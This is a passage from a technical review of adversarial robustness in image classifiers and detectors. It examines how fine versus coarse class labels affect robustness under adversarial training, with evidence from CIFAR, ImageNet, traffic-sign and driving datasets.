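| 6 | 3.0%, 1.3% | 12.1%, 4.8% |
| 4 | 12.1%, 4.8% | 35.2%, 10.8% |

The attack widens the difference between the two classes by about 6 points when the means are far apart and by 17 points when they are closer. An average over a fine-grained dataset could therefore hide classes that gain very little, like the foxes in Ahn's CIFAR-100 experiment.

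DAFA is a training method based on this analysis. It gives harder classes more weight in the loss and a larger training budget, taking both mainly from the easier classes that resemble them. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. On CIFAR-100, the worst class rose only from 1.3% to 2.3%. Moving the boundary between similar classes therefore seems to redistribute robustness more than increase it. The method also gives a *larger* training budget to a class with close neighbours, which shows that the right budget for one class depends on the budgets of the classes around it.

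### Small regions near the boundary

A recent mathematical analysis gives a more general reason why fine distinctions might be the first to go. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, considered tasks with two classes and didn't assume normal distributions. They compared a classifier's error under attack with the lowest possible error on clean data. The excess, here written E_r for an l2 budget of r, satisfies

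$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_0+B_r\right)\le E_r\le E_0+B_r.$$

E_0 is the classifier's excess error without an attack. B_r is the share of inputs that lie within r of a point where the classifier predicts a different class. These two terms resemble the earlier split into clean error and boundary error, but B_r also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

The two terms can conflict when the second class is slightly more likely in a small region of width h, but the surrounding inputs mostly belong to the first class. The classifier can ignore the region and misclassify some clean inputs, or it can assign the region to the second class and create boundaries that an attacker can exploit. In the hardest cases, ignoring the region adds about h^(β+1) to the error, where β describes how smoothly the class probabilities change, and assigning it to the second class adds about r,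 the perturbation budget. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, ignoring the region gives the lower error if it is narrower than about 0.1. This threshold rises with the budget. If similar classes differ only in small regions like these, a robust classifier should merge them first.

Zhang, Peng and Yang also calculated the best error that any method can guarantee with n training examples. In a one-dimensional case with β = 1, the excess is of the order of

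$$n^{-(1+\alpha)/3}+r^{(1+\alpha)/2}.$$

Here α describes how rare ambiguous inputs are. A smaller α allows more of them, and the formula holds for α below 1. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which remains even with exact knowledge of the distribution. With r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.016 for α = 0.8 and 0.063 for α = 0.2, ignoring constants. Similar classes probably produce more ambiguous inputs, so the second term should be larger for them, though the paper doesn't discuss class granularity.

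The analysis assumes that inputs fill the whole space, including the area around the boundary, but Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between the classes in image datasets. A boundary that runs through an empty gap puts no inputs at risk, so the unavoidable loss of accuracy could be much lower for photographs than the formula gives.

### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features a network uses as training proceeds. A feature can belong to one class, as a mane does to horses, or to several, as wheels do to cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog, but not from a truck.

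A network's reliance on shared features can be measured from its internal features on attacked pictures. Each feature is multiplied by its weight for the picture's class, and the results are averaged over the class. The measure is the sum of the positive cosine similarities between these averages, taken over every pair of classes. The table gives this total for a CIFAR-10 network at three training budgets.

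| Training budget | After 10 epochs | Most robust epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The network first learned shared features and later dropped them. With a training budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on test pictures fell from 47.8% at the most robust epoch to 42.5% at the last, while accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising, a pattern known as robust overfitting. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with l2 attacks and with a vision transformer. Training with a budget of 2/255 produced little robust overfitting and little change in the use of shared features.

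Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to training with labels that name only one class. Wheels raise the network's score for "truck" as well as "car", but when an image is labelled only "car", training penalises any score for "truck". Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels. Softer labels, which give some probability to similar classes, should therefore help the network keep shared features. When Wei and colleagues trained a network to match another network's output probabilities, it kept most of its shared features until the end of training.

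Their synthetic model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. The classifier gives weight w₁ to each class's own feature and w₂ to the shared ones. Suppose a picture's own feature has value e and its two shared features have values a and b. Each rival class also has one of these shared features, so under an l-infinity attack of size ε, the correct class beats the stronger rival by

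$$w_1(e-2\epsilon)+w_2\left(\min(a,b)-2\epsilon\right).$$

The average of e is μ, but the average of the smaller of a and b is only μ − σ/√π. Training to increase this margin therefore keeps the class's own feature while ε is below μ/2, but drops the shared features once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2. With μ = σ = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and about 0.22.

According to a second theorem, the shared features are still useful when training drops them, because a larger w₂ makes the correct class more likely to beat a given rival under attack. But the theorem considers only one rival at a time. With μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.25, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases the chance of beating a given rival from 69% to 76%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 69% to about 63%. Dropping the shared features can therefore be the right choice in this model. The measurements on real networks are better evidence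 that losing these features does harm, though overfitting could cause both the loss of shared features and the loss of robustness.

The model treats all three classes alike, so no two are siblings. To add siblings, suppose oak and maple share a foliage feature that "rocket" lacks. Foliage raises the scores of oak and maple equally, so it can't help separate them, but it makes an oak harder to turn into a rocket. An oak is usually easier to turn into a maple than into a rocket, so once the network resists changes to rocket, training puts little pressure on it to keep the foliage feature. A network that dropped this feature would lose coarse robustness and keep whatever fine robustness its other features provide.

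### Where the explanations disagree

The cat experiment fits both the distance explanation and the feature explanation. Removing the other animals leaves the nearest remaining class farther from cats, and it also makes fur a feature that only cats have.

If overlap between classes limits the gain on similar classes, the gain should level off as training images are added, whereas it should keep growing if the difficulty lies in learning. Gowal and colleagues found that additional images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the network hadn't reached a ceiling, but they didn't close the gap with CIFAR-10.

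The two explanations also differ on which mistakes appear as training continues. According to the distance explanation, confusion between siblings is the main weakness throughout, because they are the closest classes. The extended feature model predicts that late training mainly adds mistakes between coarse classes. Wei and colleagues reported only fine robust accuracy, so their results can't settle this. Running a coarse-level attack on both the most robust version and the final version of the same CIFAR-100 network would settle it.

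Bai and colleagues' penalty for separating the outputs of sibling classes offers weak support for the feature explanation. It helped the final network more than it helped the best saved version, as one would expect if it preserved shared features that the network would otherwise have dropped.

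## Does training on finer labels make a coarse classifier more robust?

Finer training labels seem to make a coarse classifier more robust with standard training alone, but it is much less clear that they add anything to adversarial training. On ImageNet, labelling the parts of each object raised robust accuracy by one percentage point, while splitting every class in two during training lowered it on three smaller datasets. In all these experiments, the task stays the same and only the training labels change.

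### Training on oaks to recognise trees

To use fine labels for a coarse task, a researcher trains a network to predict fine classes, then adds up the probabilities within each coarse class. Suppose the network assigns a picture probabilities of 0.30 for oak, 0.25 for maple and 0.45 for rocket. The most probable fine class is rocket, but oak and maple add up to 0.55, so the coarse prediction is tree. The researcher compares this network with one trained on the same pictures with coarse labels.

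Some experiments add up the network's raw scores, called logits, instead of its probabilities, which can change the predicted coarse class. If oak and maple have logits of 6 and −4 while rocket and tank have 2 and 1, adding logits puts vehicles ahead by 3 to 2, but adding probabilities puts trees ahead by about 98% to 2%. The result of comparing fine and coarse labels therefore depends partly on how the fine classes are merged.

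Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, worked out what fine labels add to the loss. If a picture's fine class y belongs to the coarse class z, and the network gives them probabilities p_y and p_z, the usual cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_y=-\log p_z-\log\frac{p_y}{p_z}.$$

The fine-label loss is the sum of the loss that coarse-label training would use and a penalty for confusing classes within the same coarse class. For example, if the network gives an image of an oak a probability of 0.4 for "oak" and 0.8 for all trees together, the loss of 0.916 consists of 0.223 for the coarse task and 0.693 for telling oaks from other trees. Learning these finer distinctions may help the network with the coarse task or interfere with it.

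An attacker can run PGD directly on the merged output, because the gradient passes through the addition. From the first step, the attack then pushes the input toward a different coarse class, instead of stopping at another fine class within the same coarse class.

### Boundaries that are too simple

Standard training tends to find simple boundaries between classes. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argued in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that these boundaries often pass too close to the data. Their toy example places small discs of points on a grid. The discs at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on belong to one class, and those at (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) and so on belong to the other. Each class forms a diagonal row, and a straight line between the rows separates them perfectly.

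That line passes within 0.35 of the centre of every disc. The nearest disc of the other class is 1 away, so a zigzag boundary could stay 0.5 from every centre. Training a network only to separate the two rows does not favour the zigzag over the line.

Sanyal and colleagues then gave every disc its own label, trained a network on these labels, and merged its predictions back into two classes. The network also had to draw boundaries between discs in the same row. Its merged boundary bent around the discs and left a wider margin than standard training on two labels did. Even in this example, adversarial training on two labels left a wider margin than training on the fine labels.

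They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, training one network on the 20 coarse labels and another on the 100 fine labels. To get coarse predictions from the second network, they summed its logits within each coarse class. They didn't use adversarial training for either network. The fine-label network made fewer coarse-class errors under PGD attacks at every perturbation budget they tried.

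Sanyal and colleagues plotted this result without reporting the numbers, and the advantage may be smaller than the plot suggests for two reasons. First, their error rate under attack includes images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so better clean accuracy could explain part of the advantage. Second, summing five logits per class can widen the gaps between class scores, which can make gradients vanish and so weaken PGD.

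Any real advantage is probably limited to small perturbations, since Ma and colleagues' standard CIFAR-100 network had no coarse accuracy left at 8/255. They took the coarse class of the network's top fine label instead of summing logits, but summing probably wouldn't have recovered much accuracy at that perturbation size.

### Why two labels can produce a fragile network

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) offered a mathematical reason why coarse labels might make a classifier fragile. In its model, the data form k clusters in d-dimensional space. Each data point is the centre of its cluster, μ_j, plus random noise. The centres all have length √d and lie at right angles to one another. About half of the clusters belong to one class and the rest to the other, much as the class "animals" might contain clusters of cats, dogs and birds.

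The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on the two class labels, using standard gradient descent. They proved that it ends up close to a multiple of

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in J_-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big),$$

where J₊ and J₋ are the clusters in each class, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network doesn't look for cats, dogs and birds separately. It compares each input with the sum of all the cluster centres in a class, which points in the same direction as their average.

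This works well on clean data, but an attacker can combine many small changes. For example, with ten clusters, five per class, the scores can be scaled so that a clean point scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. If the attacker subtracts a tenth of every centre in the correct class from the point and adds a tenth of every centre in the other class, the correct class's score drops by 5 × 0.1 to 0.5 and the other's rises to 0.5. Any larger perturbation of the same kind changes the predicted class.

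The same attack would barely affect a network with a separate detector for each cluster. The output of the correct cluster's detector would fall from 1 to 0.9, and the output of each detector for the other class would rise only to 0.1. To fool this network, the attacker would have to move the point halfway towards a single cluster of the other class.

With 3,072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR image, the attack on the averaging network needs an l2 change of about 17.5, while moving halfway to another cluster takes about 39. In general, the averaging network fails under changes proportional to √(d/k), while the best possible classifier resists changes up to a size proportional to √d, so there is more robustness to recover when each class contains more clusters.

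Li and colleagues proved that training on fine labels can recover robustness. If the network trains on the k cluster labels, gradient descent learns separate detectors for each cluster. When the cluster predictions are then merged into two classes, they remain almost perfectly accurate under input changes of up to a constant times √d.

But fine labels don't guarantee this outcome. The researchers constructed another network that classifies every cluster correctly but fails under perturbations of size proportional to √(d/k), because each of its detectors also responds to the other clusters in the same class. Gradient descent avoids that solution under their assumptions, which include a small learning rate and small initial weights.

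The proofs rely on assumptions that are far from realistic for ordinary image data. They require the dimension d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that would mean about ten billion dimensions if the hidden constant were 1. The researchers' simulation showed the same pattern with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions. Averaging also persisted when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples, so a shortage of data didn't cause it.

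The model's lack of similar classes is a more serious problem for questions about granularity. All the class centres lie at right angles to each other, so an oak is as far from a maple as from a rocket. Real classes in the same natural group share features, and averaging strengthens those features because every class in the group contributes to them. Two-label training should therefore be less fragile when the coarse classes are natural groups than when they are arbitrary collections.

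### Digits and photographs

To test the theory on images, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either two labels or ten. The coarse task on MNIST was to tell odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, it was to tell the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the other five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). To get a two-class answer from the ten-label networks, they added the logits for one group and subtracted those for the other.

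They gave all the networks standard training, then attacked both kinds with PGD at increasing l2 budgets and, in a separate test, at increasing l-infinity budgets. The ten-label networks were more robust on both datasets and in both norms as the budget grew. The results appear only as curves, so it isn't clear how many points the fine labels added at any budget.

The researchers also looked for averaging inside networks. They took a ResNet-18 that had already learned CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with the small network from their theory, and retrained only the end of the network. With two labels, each weight vector pointed about equally towards the features of all five classes in its group, while with ten labels it pointed mainly towards one class. Features from CLIP gave similar results. This is decent evidence that averaging happens in the last layers, but earlier training had already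 separated the features those layers started from.

The CIFAR-10 grouping probably favours fine labels. Its coarse classes separate cats from dogs, cars from trucks, and deer from horses, so a coarse classifier needs most of the boundaries that a fine one needs. A grouping that separated only animals from vehicles would be a better guide to what happens with natural classes.

Li and colleagues also adversarially trained a two-label network on the artificial clusters. An l2 training budget of 40, close to half the distance between two cluster centres, worked best. Adversarial training made the network learn more separate features and greatly improved its robustness, but the network remained slightly less robust than one with standard training on ten labels. The order was reversed in the example with discs. So the data determine whether fine labels or adversarial training improves robustness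 more, and neither toy example combines the two.

### Giving attacked pictures their own classes

*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2024) also adds classes during adversarial training, but needs no new information about the pictures. It splits each class into a "clean" class and an "adversarial" class, so ten classes become twenty. The split indicates whether a picture has been attacked rather than what kind of cat or truck it shows.

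For a picture of a cat, one training step works like this:

1. Pick a random wrong label from the other 18 classes.
2. Use PGD to push the picture towards that label, within a budget of 8/255.
3. Give the altered picture the label "adversarial cat" and keep "clean cat" for the original.
4. Train the network on both pictures.

At test time, the network picks the most probable of the 20 classes. If it picks either kind of cat, the answer is "cat".

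Levi and Kontorovich wanted to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They reasoned that a single boundary around both the clean and the attacked cats has to be complicated, while two separate boundaries can be simpler. In a standard bound from learning theory, the gap between training and test error for k classes is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

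where n is the number of training examples, V measures how complex the boundaries can be, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Doubling k adds only log 2 to the top of the fraction, while simpler boundaries might halve V. With V = 1,000, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, for example, the bound falls by about 29%.

The same argument would apply to real subclasses if "oak" and "maple" each had simpler boundaries than "tree". However, the argument concerns ordinary errors rather than errors under attack, and it assumes the attacker chooses the changes without reacting to the trained network. Levi and Kontorovich acknowledged both limits.

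The table compares their method with plain adversarial training on the same architecture for each dataset. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Plain adversarial training | Split classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1%, 54.5%, 51.5% | 95.0%, 54.6%, 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.7%, 28.5%, 24.1% | 75.2%, 27.2%, 18.2% |
| SVHN | 89.9%, 49.5%, 45.3% | 96.9%, 49.3%, 40.5% |

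Splitting the classes raised clean accuracy close to the level of standard training, with a gain of 18 points on CIFAR-100. But it lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 5 on SVHN, a loss that barely showed under PGD.

Levi and Kontorovich suggested that the adversarial classes had adapted to PGD, since PGD produced all the training images for those classes. They also reported higher scores, such as 50.3% on CIFAR-10, against attackers who don't know how the network merges its 20 outputs, and called an attacker who does know unrealistically powerful. But the merging rule is part of the classifier, and the other methods in the comparison faced attackers who knew the whole classifier, so the fair figure for CIFAR-10 is 40.1%.

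Giving the adversarial classes more weight in the loss recovered some robustness. At eight times the normal weight, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose to 45.9% and clean accuracy fell to 92.6%. Training became unstable at weights above ten, before the method matched the robustness of plain adversarial training. These results aren't evidence that more classes make a network more robust, though the method may still suit a user who needs to preserve clean accuracy, which was its stated purpose.

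### Labelling the parts of an object

Part annotations add a different kind of detail by marking where an animal's head, body and feet are in a picture. An attacker may find it harder to disguise several parts at once than to disturb one overall impression. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues used this idea to build classifiers in which one network divided a picture into parts and a second, very small network named the object from those parts. They tested the design on 11 broad categories because few datasets had part annotations.

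*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining more than 3,300 kinds of part in 100 pictures per class. The researchers trained another network on these outlines and used it to mark the parts in the rest of the ImageNet training pictures.

They then adversarially trained a ResNet-50 to classify the object, with small extra layers to locate its parts. The loss was the sum of the two tasks' losses, but the attack during training targeted only the object's class. They removed the extra layers after training, so the final classifier was no larger than an ordinary one.

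The comparison with plain adversarial training is unusually well controlled because both networks used the same architecture and training settings, with training perturbations of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was measured against AutoAttack on 10,000 images.

| Test | Plain adversarial training | With part annotations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
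| l-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| l2, budget of 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |

Training on part labels improved robustness in every test, but only by about one percentage point against attacks in the norm used for training. Relative to baseline accuracy, that gain is about three times as large at 8/255 as at 4/255, but only because the baseline is lower at 8/255. The gain of 2.7 points against l2 attacks is more convincing.

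The details of the method mattered more than the presence of part labels. When the researchers used only the human annotations, which cover about 8% of the training pictures, robust accuracy at 4/255 fell to 33.0%, five points below plain adversarial training. They suspected overfitting to the annotated pictures. Three simpler arrangements of the extra layers also scored below plain adversarial training, at around 37%. A finer training signal can therefore reduce robustness if it covers too few pictures or enters the network in the wrong place.

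The researchers also compared their network with the earlier design by Sitawarin and colleagues on the 11 broad categories. At 8/255, the new network had 43.7% robust accuracy and the earlier one had 39.4%. The two networks trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show that better use of parts caused the difference.

### When do fine labels help a coarse task?

Even without an attacker, training on fine labels doesn't always improve a coarse classifier. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks to separate two coarse classes, each made up of four fine classes, using CIFAR-10, MNIST and two similar datasets, one of clothes and one of Japanese characters. Training on fine labels gave better clean accuracy on the coarse task when there were few training images or the network had many weights, while training on coarse labels was better with more images or fewer weights.

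The effect of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. If the coarse task is to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, a fine-label network must also learn a boundary between cats and dogs that the task doesn't need. If the task is to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, nearly every fine boundary is also a coarse one. In small networks on CIFAR-10, fine labels consistently helped with the most mixed grouping but never with the most natural one. Convolutional networks also benefited more from fine labels when the groupings were mixed, but in AlexNet, a much larger network, the advantage stopped growing with the number of weights per picture and reversed.

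Pirovano and colleagues didn't attack any of their networks, so their results concern robustness only indirectly. The results still suggest that the CIFAR-10 finding in *Feature Averaging* may not hold for natural groups, because it came from a mixed grouping. The CIFAR-100 comparison by Sanyal and colleagues is more relevant to natural groups, because its coarse classes are mostly of that kind.

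None of these experiments compared the coarse robustness of two matching networks, one adversarially trained on subclass labels and the other on coarse labels. Sanyal and colleagues used standard training for both of their CIFAR-100 networks. The part-annotation experiment used adversarial training for both networks, but its finer labels were parts rather than subclasses. Ma and colleagues came closest. Their split system beat a single fine-label network on CIFAR-10, helped by a separately trained coarse network. This is some evidence against training on fine labels, but the two systems differed in much more than their labels.

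Fine labels may help less under adversarial training than under standard training. In the cluster simulation, adversarial training already led the network to separate its features, so fine labels would add less. Fine labels may also make the network drop features that sibling classes share, which help protect the coarse prediction. And if fine labels mainly help the standard network, they reduce the robustness gain from adversarial training by raising the baseline.

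A fair test would train on fine labels but attack the coarse prediction formed by merging them. The part-annotation method is similar in that it trains on both an object's class and its parts but attacks only the class prediction.

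## Do these results hold for traffic signs, vehicles and pedestrians?

Adversarial training can make traffic-sign classifiers much more robust to small pixel changes, by up to 62 percentage points in the most detailed experiment. The gain was largest at a perturbation size of 8/255, well above the estimated peak for CIFAR-10, because the standard sign network lost accuracy more slowly. The evidence is weaker for detectors, which must locate vehicles and pedestrians as well as classify them. Much of the gain also disappears when the attacker uses a sticker instead of faint noise.

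### Traffic signs

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 16 kinds of US road sign from the LISA dataset. They used 3,509 training pictures, or about 220 per class, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels.

The researchers first trained the network against seven-step PGD at a budget of 4/255, then continued from the same weights at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. They kept a copy after each stage and attacked every copy with 20-step PGD at four test budgets. The table gives accuracy, with the gain over the standard network in brackets.

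| Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 98.7% | 89.5% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| 4/255 | 99.1% | 97.0% (+7.4) | 91.9% (+30.3) | 56.5% (+31.9) | 12.0% (+6.9) |
| 8/255 | 98.7% | 96.7% (+7.1) | 93.6% (+32.1) | 76.2% (+51.6) | 28.1% (+23.0) |
| 16/255 | 97.0% | 95.0% (+5.5) | 92.5% (+30.9) | 86.8% (+62.1) | 54.0% (+48.9) |
| 32/255 | 65.6% | 53.8% (−35.7) | 50.8% (−10.8) | 46.1% (+21.4) | 36.5% (+31.4) |

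With training at 4, 8 or 16/255, the gain rises until 8/255 and then falls. The curve has the same shape as on CIFAR-10 but peaks at a larger perturbation. The standard sign network still classified 62% of the pictures correctly at 4/255, so adversarial training had less accuracy to recover at small perturbations.

Training at a larger budget than the attacker's also worked better than it did on CIFAR-10. Against an attack at 8/255, training at 16/255 gave 10.5 points more robust accuracy than training at 8/255 and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. Part of this advantage may come from longer training, since each stage added 30 passes through the data. Training at 32/255 produced a network that did worse than the standard one at attack budgets of 4/255 and below.

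These scores probably overstate the networks' robustness. Increasing the attack from seven to 20 PGD steps lowered the best score at 16/255 from 64.0% to 54.0%, so a stronger attack might lower it further. LISA's pictures are also video frames filmed from cars, so some test pictures may show the same physical sign as a training picture.

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on photographs of ten people's faces. The standard face network's accuracy fell to 44.0% at 2/255 and 1.7% at 4/255. Adversarial training at 16/255 raised accuracy by 44 points at 2/255, 82 at 4/255, 74 at 8/255 and 36 at 16/255, so the gain peaked at a smaller perturbation than it did on signs. Faces look more alike than road signs do, so this fits the expectation that gains on finer classes peak at smaller perturbations. However, the peak could also have moved because the face pictures were seven times as wide, or because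 the face network was much larger and already trained on other faces.

### Why similar labels can have dissimilar signs

Sixteen kinds of road sign are fine-grained labels, since they all belong to the coarse class "sign". But road authorities design signs so that drivers can tell them apart at a glance. In the United States, a stop sign is a red octagon and a yield sign is a downward-pointing triangle. Signs are therefore like the ten dissimilar bird species that Cui and colleagues picked from CUB-200, which have fine-grained labels but look as distinct as coarse classes.

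Signs of one kind also vary little. Two photographs of a stop sign differ in light, angle, distance and dirt, but both show the same printed design, while photographs of cats can vary much more. In the model with two overlapping clouds of points, sign classes would be small clouds with centres far apart. This may explain why about 220 pictures per class were enough. Against perturbations of 8/255, the network trained at 16/255 kept 89% of its clean accuracy. The WideResNet on CIFAR-100 kept 53% with 500 original pictures per class, though it faced a stronger attack.

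Speed-limit signs look alike except for their digits. Wu and colleagues show a 45 mph sign that their network classified as 30 mph after an attack altered a small rectangle. Robustness may be lower for these signs than the average over all 16 classes.

Traffic lights have a similar mix of easy and hard distinctions. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, attacked standard detectors on four datasets with four to 20 classes of light. An attack meant to change red arrows into green ones also made the detector confuse different kinds of green arrow, which the researchers attributed to the symbols' similarity.

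The dataset with only four classes was the easiest to attack. Pavlitska and colleagues suggested that the small number of classes could explain this, which would contradict the trend on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks with more classes were easier to fool. But the lights in the four-class dataset are also the smallest, at 11 × 23 pixels on average, so their size is another possible cause. The researchers did not compare adversarially trained detectors, so their results cover only the baseline from which a robustness gain would be measured.

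### Which mistakes matter on the road?

Robust accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes on the road are much more dangerous than others. A car that classifies a 50 km/h sign as a 60 km/h sign will drive slightly too fast, whereas a car that classifies a pedestrian as another car may fail to brake because it predicts that the pedestrian will keep moving along the lane.

One way to include these differences is to assign a cost c(y, j) to predicting class j when the correct class is y. For n pictures and a network h, the average cost under attack is

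$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}c\left(y_i,\,h(x_i+\delta)\right).$$

If every wrong label has a penalty of 1, R is one minus the fine robust accuracy. If only labels outside the correct coarse class have that penalty, R is one minus the coarse robust accuracy, so measuring it requires a coarse-level attack. For other penalties, measuring R requires an attack that maximizes the penalty.

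The following invented figures compare two networks on 1,000 attacked pictures.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fine label | 800 | 850 |
| One speed limit mistaken for another (cost 1) | 195 | 100 |
| Pedestrian classified as a car (cost 100) | 5 | 50 |
| Fine robust accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Coarse robust accuracy | 99.5% | 95% |
| Average cost per picture | 0.70 | 5.10 |

Network B has the better fine score, but its mistakes do about seven times as much harm. The coarse score ranks the two networks correctly here because every serious mistake confuses one coarse class with another.

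The harm a mistake causes doesn't always follow the label hierarchy. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a review of attacks on car vision, describes an experiment in which reflected sunlight made a classifier label a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. A coarse score would count that answer as correct because both labels are speed limits, and it would also count a red light classified as green as correct. Conversely, mistaking a bus for a truck may cross a coarse boundary without changing how the car should drive.

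How serious a mistake is also depends on its direction. Reading an 80 speed limit as 30 makes a car slow down unnecessarily, while reading 30 as 80 could make it speed past a school. Tian and colleagues found that confusions under attack were roughly symmetrical on general images, but one direction can be much more serious than the other.

The LISA experiment shows how average accuracy can conceal a serious failure. The network trained at 32/255 classified 65.6% of all unaltered signs correctly, but Wu and colleagues report error rates above 90% for training at this budget in a separate test on 40 unaltered pictures of stop signs. The network seems to have missed nearly all the stop signs while doing tolerably well on the rest. The network trained at 16/255 recognised 97.5% of the stop signs.

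### Detectors can also miss an object

A sign classifier receives an image already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector, which searches a whole street scene and draws a box around each object. For each candidate box, a detector such as YOLO estimates whether the box contains an object (its "objectness"), where the object's edges are, and what class it belongs to. An attacker can interfere with any of these estimates, so an attack can make the detector miss a pedestrian entirely rather than mistake the pedestrian for something else.

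Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision for each class. Average precision summarises how many objects of a class the detector finds and how many of its detections are right, over a range of confidence thresholds. A detection typically counts as right if it has the right class and its box overlaps the true box enough. Gains in mAP therefore can't be compared point for point with gains in robust accuracy.

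Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, tested YOLOv4 on street images from KITTI, which has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), and from their traffic subset of COCO, which has eight, including buses, traffic lights and stop signs. They trained it with single-step attacks at 4/255 and tested it with ten-step PGD at the same perturbation size.

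| Detector and attack | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 80.1% | 66.1% |
| Standard, attack on class labels | 77.5% | 65.3% |
| Standard, attack on objectness | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Trained on attacks on all three outputs at once, attack on objectness | 39.7% | 34.6% |
| Trained on attacks on objectness, attack on objectness | 49.4% | 33.3% |

The attack on class labels did little damage, while the attack on objectness removed about two thirds of the mAP. Most of the standard detector's weakness was therefore in separating objects from background, which is a coarser distinction than those between object classes. This means an experiment on classifiers can miss the easiest way to attack a detector. The small effect of the class attack doesn't prove that the class labels are robust, since the attack left the boxes and their objectness alone.

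Training on whichever of three separate attacks caused the greatest loss gave the best gains, 21.0 points on KITTI and 12.6 on COCO traffic. Training on all three outputs at once gained 11.2 points on KITTI and 12.4 on COCO traffic. KITTI, which has fewer classes, therefore gained more with the first method but less with the second, so the choice of training attack mattered more than the number of classes. The datasets also differ in size, as COCO traffic has about 19 times as many training pictures.

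Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) varied both the classes and the perturbation size in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*. Their detector uses four successive video frames, half a second apart, to locate the objects in the last one. They trained one version to find only cars and another to find cars and pedestrians, on KITTI and on nuScenes, a larger driving dataset.

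The table gives their results for five-step PGD training at 5/255. The gains are differences in car average precision for the one-class versions and in mAP for the two-class versions.

| Dataset and classes | No attack, standard and trained | Gain at 5/255 | Gain at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 74.8%, 62.8% | 26.8 points | 59.7 points |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 50.9%, 42.0% | 7.5 points | 36.9 points |
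| nuScenes, cars | 73.2%, 72.2% | 62.8 points | 68.0 points |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 27.6%, 27.1% | 25.0 points | 20.5 points |

The gains are smaller with two classes, mainly because the score now includes pedestrians, who are harder to detect. On KITTI, the standard two-class detector had an average precision of 73.2% for cars, almost the same as the car-only version, but only 28.7% for pedestrians. Adding pedestrians also introduces a new kind of object instead of dividing an existing class more finely. A proper test of granularity would keep the same objects and split "vehicle" into "car", "bus" and "truck".

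On nuScenes, the adversarially trained car detector kept 94% of its clean score at a perturbation budget of 10/255, while the trained two-class detector kept 76%. On KITTI, both kept about 98%. Only nuScenes therefore shows a faster decline with two classes as the budget grows.

On KITTI, training at 10/255 gave worse results than training at 5/255 at both test budgets. Against 10/255 attacks, the car detector scored 53.1% after training at 10/255 and 61.8% after training at 5/255. Here the larger training budget mainly lowered clean performance, as it often did on CIFAR-10.

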